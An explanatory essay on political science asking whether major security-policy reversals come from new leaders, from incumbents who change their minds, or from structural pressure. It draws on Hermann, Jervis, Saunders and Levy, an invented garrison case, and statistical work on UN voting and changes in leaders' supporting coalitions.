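# Do major security-policy reversals come from new leaders or from incumbents who change their minds?

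## What counts as a reversal, and the three explanations of it

A state's security policy consists of the goals it pursues in response to foreign threats and the means it uses to pursue them, such as alliances, armed forces, arms control and war. Governments often adjust these policies but rarely overturn them. One of the best-known reversals took place in the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, after 1985. Political scientists disagree about what causes reversals. Some credit the arrival of a new leader who already held different beliefs, and some credit leaders who change their minds while in office. Others think that power, money or danger would have led anyone in the job to make the same change.

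The answer affects where anyone trying to persuade a government should put their effort. If new leaders bring most reversals, the best time to make an argument is before a leader takes office, though much of that effort will go to people who never reach power. If sitting leaders often change their minds, briefing them and their advisers is worth a great deal. If circumstances cause nearly all reversals, it may be most useful to have a plan ready for when events make the old policy untenable. People who want governments to change course on AI face the same choice, because they don't have the staff or time to do everything.

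### Four sizes of change

"Reversal" needs a definition first, since almost every government can claim to have changed something. Charles Hermann (1990), in *Changing Course*, treated a foreign policy as a program that policymakers adopt to solve a problem or reach a goal outside their own jurisdiction. He then sorted changes in such programs into four levels:

- Adjustment change: the government does more or less of the same thing, or does it to a slightly different set of targets.
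- Program change: the government takes up new means for the same purpose, for example negotiation in place of military force.
- Problem or goal change: the government replaces the purpose itself, or gives it up.
- International orientation change: the government redirects its whole approach to world affairs, so that many policies shift at more or less the same time. Typically it changes its alignment with other states or its role within an alliance.

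Hermann illustrated the scale with American policy in Vietnam. After the French defeat in Indochina, the United States wanted to keep South Vietnam independent of the North and aligned with Washington. In the late 1950s and early 1960s it sent economic aid, military aid and advisers, and increased the military aid in a series of adjustments. The arrival of American combat forces in 1965 was a program change, and more adjustments followed as the military effort grew. The decision to hand the fighting back gradually to South Vietnamese troops was a second program change. The goal changed only when American policymakers came to doubt that South Vietnam could keep resisting and chose to accept its defeat rather than send combat forces back in. Hermann was unsure whether a change of orientation followed. The United States became more cautious about using large-scale force, which affected its policy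 in Angola, Central America and the Middle East, but he could not tell whether the invasion of Grenada had ended that caution.

A reversal here means any of the last three: a change in means, in goals or in overall orientation. Hermann used the same threshold for what he called major redirection. It is fairly low, so the dispatch of combat troops in 1965 counts as a reversal, though most people would call it an escalation.

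A single count of reversals across all three levels could hide differences in how often each level changes. Hermann inferred from studies of bureaucracy that resistance grows with the size of the shift, so governments change means more easily than goals, and goals more easily than orientation. A leader might therefore change means fairly often and goals almost never. *French foreign policy*, a chapter that applies Hermann's categories to France since 1990, gives some support to this idea. France restructured its means and built up defense partnerships after the Cold War, while its fundamental goals changed relatively little in thirty years. *Foreign Policy Change* (Haesebrouck and Joly, 2020) reviewed the field and found several conceptions of change in use, so different totals from two studies should be compared with caution.

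### Turnover, conversion and structure

Turnover is the replacement of a head of government or effective ruler by another person. It explains a reversal when the newcomer arrived with different beliefs and acted on them. In *Transformative Choices*, Elizabeth Saunders (2009) compared how John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson approached Vietnam while working within the same domestic institutions and the same Cold War. She used archives and historical sources to establish what each had believed before becoming president. In her account, Kennedy thought threats came from the way smaller states were organized at home, so he chose a strategy of deep interference in South Vietnamese affairs. Johnson thought threats came from how states behaved abroad, and he concentrated on defeating aggression from the North. The comparison is strong on what stayed constant between the two men but weaker on what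 Kennedy would have done in 1965, because he did not live to face that decision.

A new leader brings more than new beliefs. Hermann pointed out that rulers depend on constituencies to stay in office, such as a party faction, the military or large landowners. The party or social groups a leader depends on for this are the leader's supporting coalition. An election that replaces the leader often replaces the coalition too, and the new government may drop a policy because its own supporters never liked it. New leaders can also reorganize departments and appoint people with no stake in the old policy. An advocate would want to know which of these causes a reversal, since a briefing can change a candidate's beliefs much more easily than it can change who votes for the candidate.

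Conversion means that a sitting leader comes to hold a different belief and changes policy because of it. If the leader changes policy under pressure but keeps the old belief, the change is tactical. Saunders drew much the same distinction, writing that a new strategy in the middle of a military intervention may be a reluctant adjustment to battlefield or political realities. Such a leader may improvise for a while and then make the next decision based on the old belief, so a tactical change is liable to fade when the pressure does.

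A leader who converts has not necessarily become wiser, and may have drawn a false lesson from a failure and reversed a sound policy. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, counted incorrect learning as an important source of policy change.

A structural explanation holds that power, economics or threat would have forced the change on any leader. Saunders presented it as a rival to her own view. It implies that all leaders in similar situations, with similar capabilities, should make the same calculation of costs and benefits. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, described the underlying belief that the international system, domestic politics and institutions leave individual leaders little influence. They thought their colleagues had dismissed the role of individuals too quickly.

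Many scholars have held that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 had Al Gore been president. Frank Harvey made a structural argument against this view in a book reviewed in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*. He examined Gore's personality and political outlook and the views of Gore's likely advisers, and concluded that Gore would in all probability have followed the same path as George W. Bush. The reviewer thought the analysis unusually rigorous. Even so, Harvey could reach a conclusion about circumstances only by closely studying one man and his probable advisers.

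One common reply to structural accounts is that leaders have to interpret their circumstances. Juliet Kaarbo quotes Margaret Hermann and Joe Hagan, who argue that leaders define the constraints on their state and plan according to how they perceive them. The other is that the same pressure usually leaves several policies open. Stein (1994), in *Political learning by doing*, called both shifts in international power and generational change "indeterminate" explanations of the Soviet change. Charles Hermann cited Burma as a case with no new outside pressure. General Ne Win and his Revolutionary Council took the country into deep isolation because they preferred it.

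Neither reply rules out structural explanations entirely. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, suggests that leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine, and also when the "room is on fire," in Robert Jervis's phrase, and anyone would respond the same way. Leaders matter in the wide range of situations in between, where there are several reasonable options. Reversals of a central policy are hardly routine, so most of the dispute is about how many options the leader had.

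The explanations can also work together. Hermann listed four sources of major change: a determined leader, a group of advocates inside the bureaucracy, a shift among the domestic groups that keep the government in power, and an external shock, meaning a large, visible event abroad that a government cannot ignore. He expected these sources to interact, and a shock might well prompt a leader to change policy. If another leader would not have changed policy in response, the shock alone does not explain the reversal.

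### Why a new policy does not prove a new belief

The table sorts reversals by who carried them out and by whether that person's belief changed while in office.

| | Belief stayed the same in office | Belief changed in office |
|---|---|---|
| **Same leader** | Tactical change | Conversion |
| **New leader** | Turnover, if the newcomer arrived with different views; otherwise outside pressure or a new supporting coalition | Turnover and conversion together |

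Structure has no cell of its own because structural pressure can be present in all four. The lower right cell, which is easy to overlook, includes new leaders who arrive without firm views on security and form them in office, which is how Stein reads Gorbachev. If every reversal must be attributed to either a new leader or a changed mind, the choice of category for such cases can skew the totals.

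An outside observer sees the policy and has to infer the belief. Bennett and Howlett warned in 1992 that researchers may know that learning has occurred only because policy has changed, which makes it circular to explain the change by the learning. Starting from this warning, Plümer's *When does policy learning lead to policy change?* splits the process into three steps: a policymaker's beliefs change, then the policymaker's preferences among policies change, and then the government's actual output changes. The process can stop after either of the first two steps, so a leader may have a change of mind and do nothing. It can also produce a policy that does not match the new belief. Plümer cites a study by Busetti and Righettini, who found all four combinations among Italian municipalities that ran a food stamp program during the COVID-19 pandemic: learning with change, learning without change,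 change without learning, and neither. National security is a very different field, but the same reasoning applies.

In security policy, too, politicians' actions can be a poor guide to their beliefs. Saunders (2022), in *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy*, notes that many of the Democratic senators who supported the Iraq War had significant doubts about it but thought that a vote for war would help their presidential prospects.

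Hermann's account of Ronald Reagan and the Philippines shows that a reversal can be hard to classify even when the record is good. Reagan was personally close to the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. After the opposition leader Benigno Aquino was assassinated in August 1983, more and more American officials turned against Marcos, but policy could not change without Reagan. His senior advisers finally convinced him at a White House meeting on February 23, 1986. On Hermann's account, Reagan may have decided that Marcos no longer deserved American support, which would be a conversion, or only that Marcos was finished, which would be a tactical change.

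Levy raised a further complication in a note on Bayesian learning, the textbook model in which people revise probabilities strictly according to the evidence. If the evidence alone determines the new belief, the leader's mind has no independent effect, and the process looks more like adjustment to structure. Conversion is therefore a separate explanation only if a different leader would have drawn a different lesson from the same events. Evidence that a leader sincerely changed his or her mind does not establish that.

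### What different kinds of evidence can show

Hermann argued that incumbents can make profound shifts in foreign policy, and named Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Lyndon Johnson, Fidel Castro and Richard Nixon as leaders who changed course themselves. He noted that people might otherwise conclude that such shifts almost always require a change of government. His examples don't show how often incumbents reverse course, and he wasn't trying to find out, since he limited his essay to governments that correct their own policies.

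Questions about frequency call for statistics. Researchers can follow many countries over many years, including uneventful ones, as Böller and Wenzelburger (2024) set out to do for liberal democracies in *Grasping Foreign and Security Policy Change*. But because such data record only conduct, they cannot distinguish a leader who changed their mind from one who changed policy for tactical reasons, or a leader who took office already convinced from one who learned in the first year.

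The claim that reversals come "mainly" from new leaders is also ambiguous, because it could refer to their yearly rate of reversal or to their share of all reversals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader has a 10% chance of reversing a policy in the first year and a 3% chance in each of the next seven. A reversal is then more than three times as likely in the first year as in any later one, yet the later years together produce about twice as many reversals (21 for every 10). New leaders would have the higher rate even though established leaders made most of the reversals. An advocate deciding when to act should look at the rate, while a historian asking where reversals have come from might reasonably look at the share.

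Case histories provide better evidence about beliefs, because a historian can read the memoranda and compare what a leader said in private before and after a reversal. Their weakness is how the cases are selected. Hermann cites eight case studies, assembled by K. J. Holsti, of countries that changed their alignment. Personality and perception were a powerful explanation in seven of the eight, compared with four for the next most frequent factor, non-military threats. This is weaker support for the importance of leaders than it appears, because all eight countries had realigned. The set cannot show how many leaders had similar perceptions and changed nothing. Famous reversals also tend to involve famous leaders, which may be part of why those reversals are well known.

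Researchers can try to measure beliefs more directly by coding a leader's speeches or surveying politicians. In a 2022 review, Saunders warns that what politicians think about most during a survey may differ from what matters in a real crisis, when career and party concerns affect the decision.

Structural claims are the hardest to test because they concern what a different leader would have done in the same situation, which nobody can observe. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warned that historians are tempted by "counterfactuals of convenience", imagined alternatives that support the interpretation they already favor, and called for explicit rules for judging counterfactuals. Saunders's comparison of two presidents in one war is about as close to such a test as history offers, but Johnson inherited a war that Kennedy's choices had already altered.

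## Why beliefs should resist change in office, and what could move them

Some theories of policy change start from what leaders believe, others from whom they have to please. An invented case helps compare them. In her first year in office, a prime minister sends 5,000 soldiers to guard a neighboring country's border province against a militia. She tells parliament that the militia's raids will halve within two years. There were 20 raids in the year before the soldiers arrived, then 25, 30 and 35 in the three years since. Her party backed the mission, the opposition voted against it, and the defense ministry has built bases in the province.

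### What holds a belief in place

Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, drawing on psychology experiments and diplomatic history, that decision-makers tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He expected the tendency to be stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when people are confident in their theory. In one experiment he cites, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman tested people with playing cards, some with the suit in the wrong color, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to identify the odd cards and sometimes took them for normal ones at first. After correctly identifying one, they spotted others much faster.

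The prime minister's evidence is far more ambiguous than a playing card. Thirty-five raids may mean that the mission is failing, that the militia is desperate, or that soldiers now report raids that villagers used to keep quiet about. None of these readings is absurd, and she will probably prefer one that gives her no reason to change her policy.

Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. Governments judge each other's intentions despite noise and deliberate deception, and a leader who revised her views after every report would never keep a policy long enough to find out whether it worked. He pointed out that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own hypotheses much as Neville Chamberlain did. Churchill was right about Hitler, but not because he was more open to evidence. Drawing on Jervis's later work, Saunders similarly argues that bias lets leaders filter information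 and decide efficiently. Jervis still expected decision-makers to err more often by clinging to an established view than by abandoning it too quickly.

How evidence arrives may also matter. Jervis suggested that when it comes in small pieces, people can dismiss each piece or make a small exception for it. When it comes all at once, the contradiction is clearer and a major rethink is more likely. The prime minister has had to explain away only five extra raids a year, but a single report covering the whole period would show her a 75% increase. An adviser who passes on each new figure as it comes in may therefore be less persuasive than one who waits and presents them together, although waiting is risky when soldiers are in danger.

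The prime minister also has a personal stake in the mission because she started it. Hermann cites research showing that policymakers tend to credit their policy for successes and blame outside events for failures. They may also change what they say they expected, so she might now describe the mission as a way to reassure an ally. She is a culpable leader, meaning one who shares responsibility for starting the policy, so admitting that it failed would mean admitting that she judged badly. A successor who had no part in the decision could end the mission without that embarrassment, even if the two agreed about everything else. Scholars have tested this argument on leaders in wartime.

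Leaders are also short of time. Jervis noted that people interpret a message in light of whatever is on their minds when they receive it. If the prime minister is in the middle of a budget dispute, she may read the report on the raids as a request for money. Hermann expected a government coping with a crisis or several major problems to be less likely to notice an opportunity, though he thought officials would readily notice a sudden and serious threat. Neither measured how much leaders learn in office. But if a leader has little time to think about an issue until it becomes urgent, the beliefs she brought to office matter a great deal, as Saunders argued of Kennedy and Johnson.

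Advisers could make up for a leader's lack of time, but the leader often chooses them. Saunders notes that people may rise to important foreign policy posts because of their relationship with the leader. Jervis worried that the officials who analyze information would think too much alike, and recommended that leaders keep devil's advocates, preferably people who believe the unpopular view. He suggested that the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor might have surprised the government less if someone had had the job of arguing that Japan would attack there. He acknowledged that this would take resources and increase internal dissension. Advisers who disagree may also keep quiet. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's argument that the American government did not learn from the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, partly because "subordinates were at personal risk if they told the truth."

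Finally, the organizations that carry out a policy may come to depend on it. Jervis's example was the CIA, which would have lost its unique place in government if Washington had decided that espionage and subversion no longer mattered much to American security. He was not surprised that the agency interpreted information in ways that stressed the need for its methods. The prime minister's defense ministry has a similar interest in its bases.

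Hermann's propositions suggest that involving more agencies both helps and hinders a government in recognizing that a policy is failing. When several agencies with different missions watch events abroad, one of them is more likely to notice a failure. But when many agencies must agree to a policy, its goals tend to be vaguer and there is more resistance to admitting failure. A large government may therefore contain people who know that a policy is failing long before the government as a whole admits it.

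It is hard to tell how much bureaucratic resistance matters in practice. Such resistance appeared in only two of Holsti's eight cases of realignment, but those cases leave out any government whose officials blocked the change.

### Learning, and how deep it goes

Leaders can still change their minds in office. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, adopts Levy's 1994 definition of learning. Under this definition, a person learns when observing and interpreting experience leads them to change a belief, become more or less confident in one, or develop new beliefs, skills or procedures.

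Levy distinguished two kinds of learning. Diagnostic learning changes a person's view of the situation, including what other actors want and what they are capable of. Causal learning changes a person's view of cause and effect, and so of which strategies work. If the prime minister discovers that a foreign government is paying the militia, her learning is diagnostic, and she may keep the soldiers where they are and put pressure on that government. If she concludes that foreign soldiers provoke raids, her learning is causal, and it is much harder for her to justify keeping the garrison.

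Levy also separated learning from policy change, much as Plümer does. In his sequence, as Bar-Siman-Tov describes it, a leader who has come to want a different policy must still overcome obstacles and build a consensus, and institutions and political processes must support the change. The prime minister could decide that the garrison was a mistake and still leave the soldiers in place because withdrawal would split her party.

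Experience can also harden a belief. Jervis thought this happened to Anthony Eden, who left the British government in the 1930s over his views. Events proved Eden right, which probably made him quicker to see other opponents, such as Egypt's President Nasser, as new Hitlers. Levy notes that several leaders invoked the "lessons of Munich," from Harry Truman in Korea to George Bush in the Persian Gulf War. They had learned from history in Levy's sense, but a lesson from one crisis can become the fixed belief that a leader brings to the next.

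The psychologist Philip Tetlock described foreign policy beliefs as layered. At the bottom are tactical beliefs about what works in a particular situation, then strategic beliefs about how to reach the country's goals, and at the top fundamental assumptions and aims. He expected leaders to give up tactics first, to reconsider strategy only after repeated tactical failures, and to question their basic aims only after repeated strategic failures. The prime minister would begin by moving the patrols or sending more soldiers. If these changes kept failing, she might ask whether a garrison can stop raids at all, and try to negotiate with the militia. She would ask whether the province's security is worth her country's trouble only much later, if ever.

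Hermann also expected means to change before goals, but attributed this to organizations' resistance to large shifts. If that resistance is the main obstacle, a determined prime minister can get around it by moving officials and making new appointments, but a reorganization won't help if the obstacle is her own deepest assumptions. A leader without settled views on an issue, whom Stein calls an uncommitted thinker, would be an exception to Tetlock's pattern because such a leader has less to defend.

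A policy can also change more than the beliefs behind it. The political scientist Ernst Haas used the word "adaptation" for cases in which leaders see that their measures no longer work and try others without questioning their beliefs about cause and effect. He counted even a change of goals as adaptation if those beliefs stayed the same. The prime minister might abandon the province because this garrison costs too much, while still believing that garrisons stop raids. On Hermann's scale that is a change of goal, but she has learned almost nothing about garrisons and might send one somewhere else next year.

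Bar-Siman-Tov adds that leaders have little incentive to rethink their beliefs while adaptation works reasonably well. If new patrol routes reduced the raids to 28 for a year, the prime minister might put off that rethinking until the raids increased again.

### Failure and the seven stages of a decision

Hermann reviewed research on domestic politics, bureaucracy, learning and cybernetics (the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback). He found that researchers in all four fields assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that failure drives change. People learn from failure that their picture of a problem is wrong, and critics inside the government can use it against defenders of the old policy. Failure can also turn supporters against the leader. Hermann did not test whether failure drives change.

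In the Arab-Israeli conflict, failure was evidently not enough by itself to change leaders' beliefs. Bar-Siman-Tov points out that four wars between 1948 and 1970 did not lead to the kind of learning that reduces a conflict, while the war of 1973 did. He considers whether the cause was the pain of that war, its indecisive outcome, leaders who were more sensitive to costs, or Henry Kissinger's energetic mediation, but does not claim to know. Failure may not be necessary either, since Burma's rulers chose isolation without any new outside pressure, and Bar-Siman-Tov lists past success among the possible causes of learning. It seems safer to treat failure as an opportunity for change that only some leaders take.

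Hermann's four sources of change, which he called agents, suggest who might initiate it. The prime minister might impose a new course herself. Mid-level officials might also initiate change, though they need access to top leaders. They often see before their superiors that a policy isn't working and know how to get around resistance. Hermann's example was Canada's effort in the early 1970s to become more independent of the United States. Holsti found that two subdivisions of the Department of External Affairs took the initiative and the Cabinet basically responded.

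A change in the groups that sustain the government can change policy without persuading anybody. Hermann suggested that the United States may have cut foreign agricultural aid sharply because population shifts and Supreme Court rulings on equal congressional districts removed the powerful rural members of Congress who had protected it. External shocks force a government to pay attention. If the militia killed 40 soldiers in one night, the prime minister could not treat the attack as five more raids.

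Any of these agents still has to go through a decision process, which Hermann divided into seven stages. He wrote for scholars, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference from his propositions.

| Stage | What makes change more likely, according to Hermann | What a persuader could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial expectations | Policymakers set specific goals and the results are publicly visible | Ask for measurable goals with dates when the government adopts the policy |
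| 2. Events abroad | Something happens that conflicts with what policymakers expected | Prepare, since a persuader can rarely cause such events |
| 3. Recognition of the conflict | Policymakers think a practical solution exists, or a trusted source brings the news | Offer a remedy with the warning, through someone the leader trusts |
| 4. Connection to the policy | Repairs have repeatedly failed, or someone forcefully disputed the policy at the start | Put objections on record early |
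| 5. Development of alternatives | People with no stake in the old policy know of other tools, and some options already exist | Have a worked-out plan ready |
| 6. Consensus among those with authority | Everyone whose approval is necessary accepts the change | Find out who has not yet agreed |
| 7. Implementation | The officials who must carry out the policy helped to shape it | Involve those officials before the decision |

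The prime minister's promise to parliament that raids would fall by half in two years helps at the first stage, because it makes it harder for her to claim that she expected something else. At the fourth stage, an objection that was rejected earlier may become useful. An official who warned in writing that a garrison would provoke raids gives her a ready explanation for what has gone wrong, although she may not welcome it from that official.

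Jervis and Hermann had much the same idea about the third stage. Jervis thought people are especially sensitive to evidence of grave danger when they believe they can protect themselves from it. A warning without a remedy may therefore be easier to ignore, even if the danger is just as great.

At the sixth stage, a single person can delay the whole process. In the Philippine case, most of Reagan's senior advisers had turned against Marcos well before Reagan did, so trying to persuade them further would have achieved little.

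Hermann cautioned that real decisions pause and return to earlier stages instead of moving neatly from one to the next, and that his propositions did not form a theory of change. They are best used as a checklist of points where a good argument can stall.

### Leaders who answer to different people

Other theories give beliefs only a small role. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that leaders want to stay in office and must keep a supporting coalition satisfied to do so. Brett Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes applied similar reasoning to foreign policy. They argue that groups in society gain or lose from alliances, trade and war, and that leaders choose policies that suit the groups they depend on. Policy should therefore change when a new leader depends on different groups, and mostly stay the same when the new leader inherits the old supporters.

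Suppose the prime minister depends on voters near the border, who want the garrison, and on companies that supply it. On this theory, the soldiers should stay if her deputy replaces her and keeps those supporters. They should come home if the opposition wins with the votes of distant cities that pay for the mission and get little from it. It makes no difference to this prediction whether the opposition leader privately thinks the garrison works.

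Leeds and Mattes expect a change of coalition to matter less in democracies than in dictatorships. A democratic leader needs broad support, so the old and new coalitions probably share many interests. A dictator may depend on a small group of officers or one region, and a successor's supporters may have nothing in common with them.

The coalition theory also allows for reversals by incumbents. Hermann noted that a government may change a policy to avoid defeat, or because its main supporters' attitudes have changed. If the border voters grew tired of soldiers dying, the prime minister could make a tactical change and bring the troops home without changing her mind. The theory is therefore mainly about changes in whom a leader must please, and a change of leader is only the most visible way for that to happen.

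The main difficulty in explaining a reversal by either beliefs or coalitions is that the two tend to change together. People who oppose a war tend to vote for a candidate who opposes it too. When that candidate wins and ends the war, it's hard to say whether belief or the need for votes led to the decision.

### Where the predictions conflict

The table compares what should happen if one influence on the decision outweighed the others.

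| What happens | Leader's beliefs | Stake in the past decision | Supporting coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids keep rising slowly and the prime minister stays | She tries new tactics and keeps the mission | She keeps the mission and blames outside events | She keeps the mission while her supporters want it |
| Her supporters turn against the mission and she stays | She keeps the mission unless she also changes her mind | She keeps the mission | She ends the mission |
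| A deputy who always doubted the mission takes over with the same supporters | The deputy ends it | The deputy may end it, unless he shares responsibility for it | The deputy keeps it |
| The opposition wins | The new leader ends it if she arrived opposed to it | The new leader is free to end it | The new leader ends it |

Reversals after an opposition victory are the least useful for choosing between these theories, because they are consistent with all of them. They are also the reversals people notice most. Successions within the same party are more informative because the coalition changes less. Saunders's comparison of Kennedy with Johnson, his Democratic successor, is therefore some evidence against a pure coalition theory, though it covers only one pair of presidents.

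A sudden shock is harder to interpret. If the militia killed 40 soldiers in a night, Jervis's point about evidence that arrives all at once implies that the prime minister would be more likely to rethink her policy. Her stake in the decision would make her less likely to, since withdrawing would amount to admitting that the soldiers had died for a mistake. On the coalition theory, her response would depend on the border voters, who might demand either revenge or withdrawal. On a structural explanation, any prime minister would respond in the same way, so her own history would be irrelevant.

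The theories also differ about when in a leader's tenure a reversal should come. If leaders rely on the beliefs they brought to office, most reversals should come soon after someone with different views takes over. If Tetlock is right that leaders reconsider strategy only after repeated tactical failures, some incumbents should reverse late, once they have no tactical fixes left to try. The coalition theory predicts reversals when a leader's support changes, which could happen at any point. Many reversals late in long tenures would therefore count against the view that leaders mostly rely on their earlier beliefs, unless their supporters had changed in the meantime.

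## Statistical comparisons of new leaders with incumbents

To compare new leaders with incumbents, researchers need a measure of foreign policy that exists for almost every country in almost every year. Political scientists have relied heavily on voting in the United Nations General Assembly, which comes closer to this than wars or arms agreements do. Nearly all states vote there on many resolutions a year, while most countries in most years have neither a war nor an arms agreement.

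### Votes at the United Nations

Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, measured how much each country's voting pattern changed from one year to the next. Their data cover 165 countries from 1946 to 2008, for a total of 7,049 country-years (one country observed in one year). They checked whether a new leader had come to power and whether that leader's supporting coalition was different from the previous leader's.

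In nondemocracies, voting moved about 38% more when a new leader arrived with a new coalition than it otherwise would have. The model used the logarithm of yearly movement, so the coefficient of 0.323 corresponds to a multiplier of e^0.323, or about 1.38. In democracies, the effect of a new leader with a new coalition was not statistically significant. New leaders who kept the old coalition made no significant difference either.

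This favors the coalition theory over one based only on leaders' beliefs. Mattes and colleagues concluded that scholars should look less at leadership change itself and more at changes in the groups leaders answer to.

This finding is weaker evidence against the importance of leaders' beliefs than it appears. A party or junta that chooses its own next leader will usually choose someone who agrees with the last one, so many of these successions involve little change of belief. The average could also obscure a few successors who thought very differently, or the data could be too noisy to show a modest effect.

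It's also unclear how much these votes have to do with security. In the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) described UN voting as an executive decision on which the public is much less engaged than on trade. A leader can therefore change it easily but may have little reason to. A country can also vote differently on many resolutions while keeping the same army, allies and enemies. A lasting shift in votes might accompany what Hermann called a change of orientation, but one year's movement is very weak evidence of whether a reversal took place.

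### How much of the movement came with new coalitions

The 38% is a difference in rates, and new leaders' share of all movement also depends on how often they arrive. New leaders with new coalitions came to power in only 197 of the 4,169 nondemocratic country-years, or just under 5%. If voting moves by one unit in each of the other years, the totals are roughly these:

| Nondemocratic country-years | Number | Movement per year | Total movement | Share of total |
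|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leader with a new coalition | 197 | 1.38 | 272 | 6% |
| All others | 3,972 | 1.00 | 3,972 | 94% |

About 94% of the movement in votes happened under incumbents or under successors who kept the old supporters. The remaining 6% overstates the contribution of new coalitions, because votes would have moved somewhat in those years anyway. The extra movement under new coalitions was about 75 units, less than 2% of the total.

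But incumbents did not necessarily make 94% of the reversals. The resolutions change from year to year, so much of the movement in an ordinary year is noise. If three quarters of it is noise, and a year with a new coalition contains the same amount of noise, then years with new coalitions account for about 11% of the real movement. For them to account for half, noise would have to make up about 98% of the movement in an ordinary year. That is possible, since governments rarely overturn a central policy, but we can't tell from these data.

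A yearly count of new leaders can also miss some of the reversals they cause. The General Assembly holds most of its votes between September and December, so a ruler who seizes power in late November has little effect on that year's record. If she then spends two years removing her predecessor's officials before she changes policy, the change will come when she is counted as an incumbent. It would still be due to turnover in the sense used here, because she already held the belief behind it when she took power.

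### Why Gorbachev's arrival counts as no change

These results depend on how researchers decide that a coalition has changed. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) introduced CHISOLS, a dataset that records such changes. It covers countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. "SOLS change" (for "source of leader support") is the term for a change of supporting coalition in QoG, a Swedish database that republishes the data. The yearly count on QoG's page *Number of SOLS changes in the year* leaves out minor changes and changes that lasted 30 days or less.

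The coders could not survey the supporters of every dictator since 1919, so they relied on rules. For nondemocracies, they built these rules on a classification of regimes. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, distinguishes three outcomes when an autocrat loses power. Elected leaders may replace the ruling group, a different group may set up a new autocracy, or someone from the ruling group may take over while the regime survives. In a single-party regime, the coders treat the party as the leader's source of support, so a new leader does not count as a change of coalition as long as the party stays in power.

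Under this rule, Gorbachev's accession in March 1985 does not count as a coalition change, because the Communist Party of the Soviet Union chose him, as it had chosen his predecessors. The same is true of Nikita Khrushchev's rise after Stalin and Deng Xiaoping's after Mao Zedong. Yet all three leaders took their countries in markedly different directions from their predecessors.

The rule is practical because coders can apply it the same way everywhere without judging which faction was dominant in, say, Vietnam or Cuba. But factions can matter greatly to a leader. The ICPP's *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1980), an entry in a comparative survey of political parties, describes how Khrushchev labeled his opponents "antiparty" and removed them from the Central Committee. It also notes that the Soviet Union had a stable single-party system despite numerous changes of leader. The rule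 treats Khrushchev's supporters in the party and Stalin's as the same group, although they were not identical.

If the group of new leaders who kept the old coalition contains some hidden changes of coalition, its average movement should be higher than it would be with perfect coding. The effect was still not significant, so the rule probably didn't create the null result. The rule does, however, put the best-known Soviet reversal in a category where new leaders made no detectable difference on average. Mattes and colleagues noted that their 2015 article used coding from before the final release, so the classification of some other years may since have changed.

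### Alliances, sanctions, trade and rivalries

In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) looked beyond UN votes to military alliances, economic sanctions and trade, because if coalitions affected only UN votes, they would explain little about security policy. These policies differ in how deeply they divide society, how much control a leader has over them, and whether international law makes them binding. For example, a legislature may have to approve an alliance, and leaving one early can break a treaty.

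Leeds and Mattes found support for their argument in data on alliances, UN votes and sanctions. Leaders with new coalitions were more likely to change policy, and democracies were generally more consistent. However, the sanctions result largely disappears when the data include the United States, a substantial exception given how often the country imposes them. Mattes explained that the United States uses sanctions very consistently.

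Trade did not fit the pattern, since changes in trade followed new coalitions in both democracies and nondemocracies. One reason could be that trade has obvious winners and losers at home, so a new government's supporters have more to gain from a change.

Mattes offered two reasons why new leaders in democracies change policy less. One is that large coalitions overlap. If successive coalitions were random samples of the population, half the supporters of a president who needs 50% of the voters would also have backed the predecessor, compared with one in twenty for an oligarch who needs 5%. Real coalitions aren't random, and two successive majorities in a polarized country may overlap much less.

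The other reason is that democratic leaders meet more resistance. When Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines, he announced that he would move away from the United States and toward China. Mattes attributed Duterte's failure partly to a bureaucracy in which the American alliance was ingrained. In South Africa, judges derailed the government's plan to leave the International Criminal Court by ruling that it needed parliament's approval. American presidents have run into similar limits. In his first term, Donald Trump criticized NATO constantly but did not leave it, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia.

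These examples cast some doubt on whether the null results for democracies are good evidence about leaders' beliefs. Duterte apparently wanted a different policy, but a study that counts only completed changes would treat him much like a president who had never wanted one. The distinction matters to advocates because persuading such a leader again would achieve nothing, whereas persuading officials or legislators might help.

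The estimates may also be a poor guide to democracies today. The data end in 2018, and Mattes worried that polarization could make leaders more eager to undo the other side's policies. In Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, Leeds suggested that Britain leaving the European Union and some of Trump's changes might be exceptions. They might also be early signs that the pattern is weakening, but researchers would need data from many more changes of government to tell.

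The end of a long rivalry between two states is closer to the reversals at issue here. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) used CHISOLS data and reported that a rivalry was much more likely to end when a rival state underwent a change of coalition. Earlier research had used changes of regime as a stand-in for changes in the ruling group. The new data allowed the paper to separate the two, and it found that a change of regime had its own effect.

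Of the large statistical results, this is probably the strongest evidence that coalitions matter, because ending a rivalry usually means changing a goal or an orientation. But the Cold War again doesn't fit well. If it ended in 1989, it ended without a coalition change on the Soviet side under the single-party rule, and George H. W. Bush had succeeded another Republican. Someone relying only on the average would have expected the largest reversal of the period to follow a coalition change.

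### Whether leaders still matter under outside pressure

Even if all these results are correct, outside pressure might still decide the important cases. If it does, the effect of turnover should shrink as that pressure grows.

DiLorenzo and Rooney (2020) used UN votes to study the effects of political turnover in *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency*. They considered outside influences from a country's security environment, its socialization into international norms, and its economic dependence. According to Old Dominion University, they found that the effects of turnover persisted across a wide range of international conditions.

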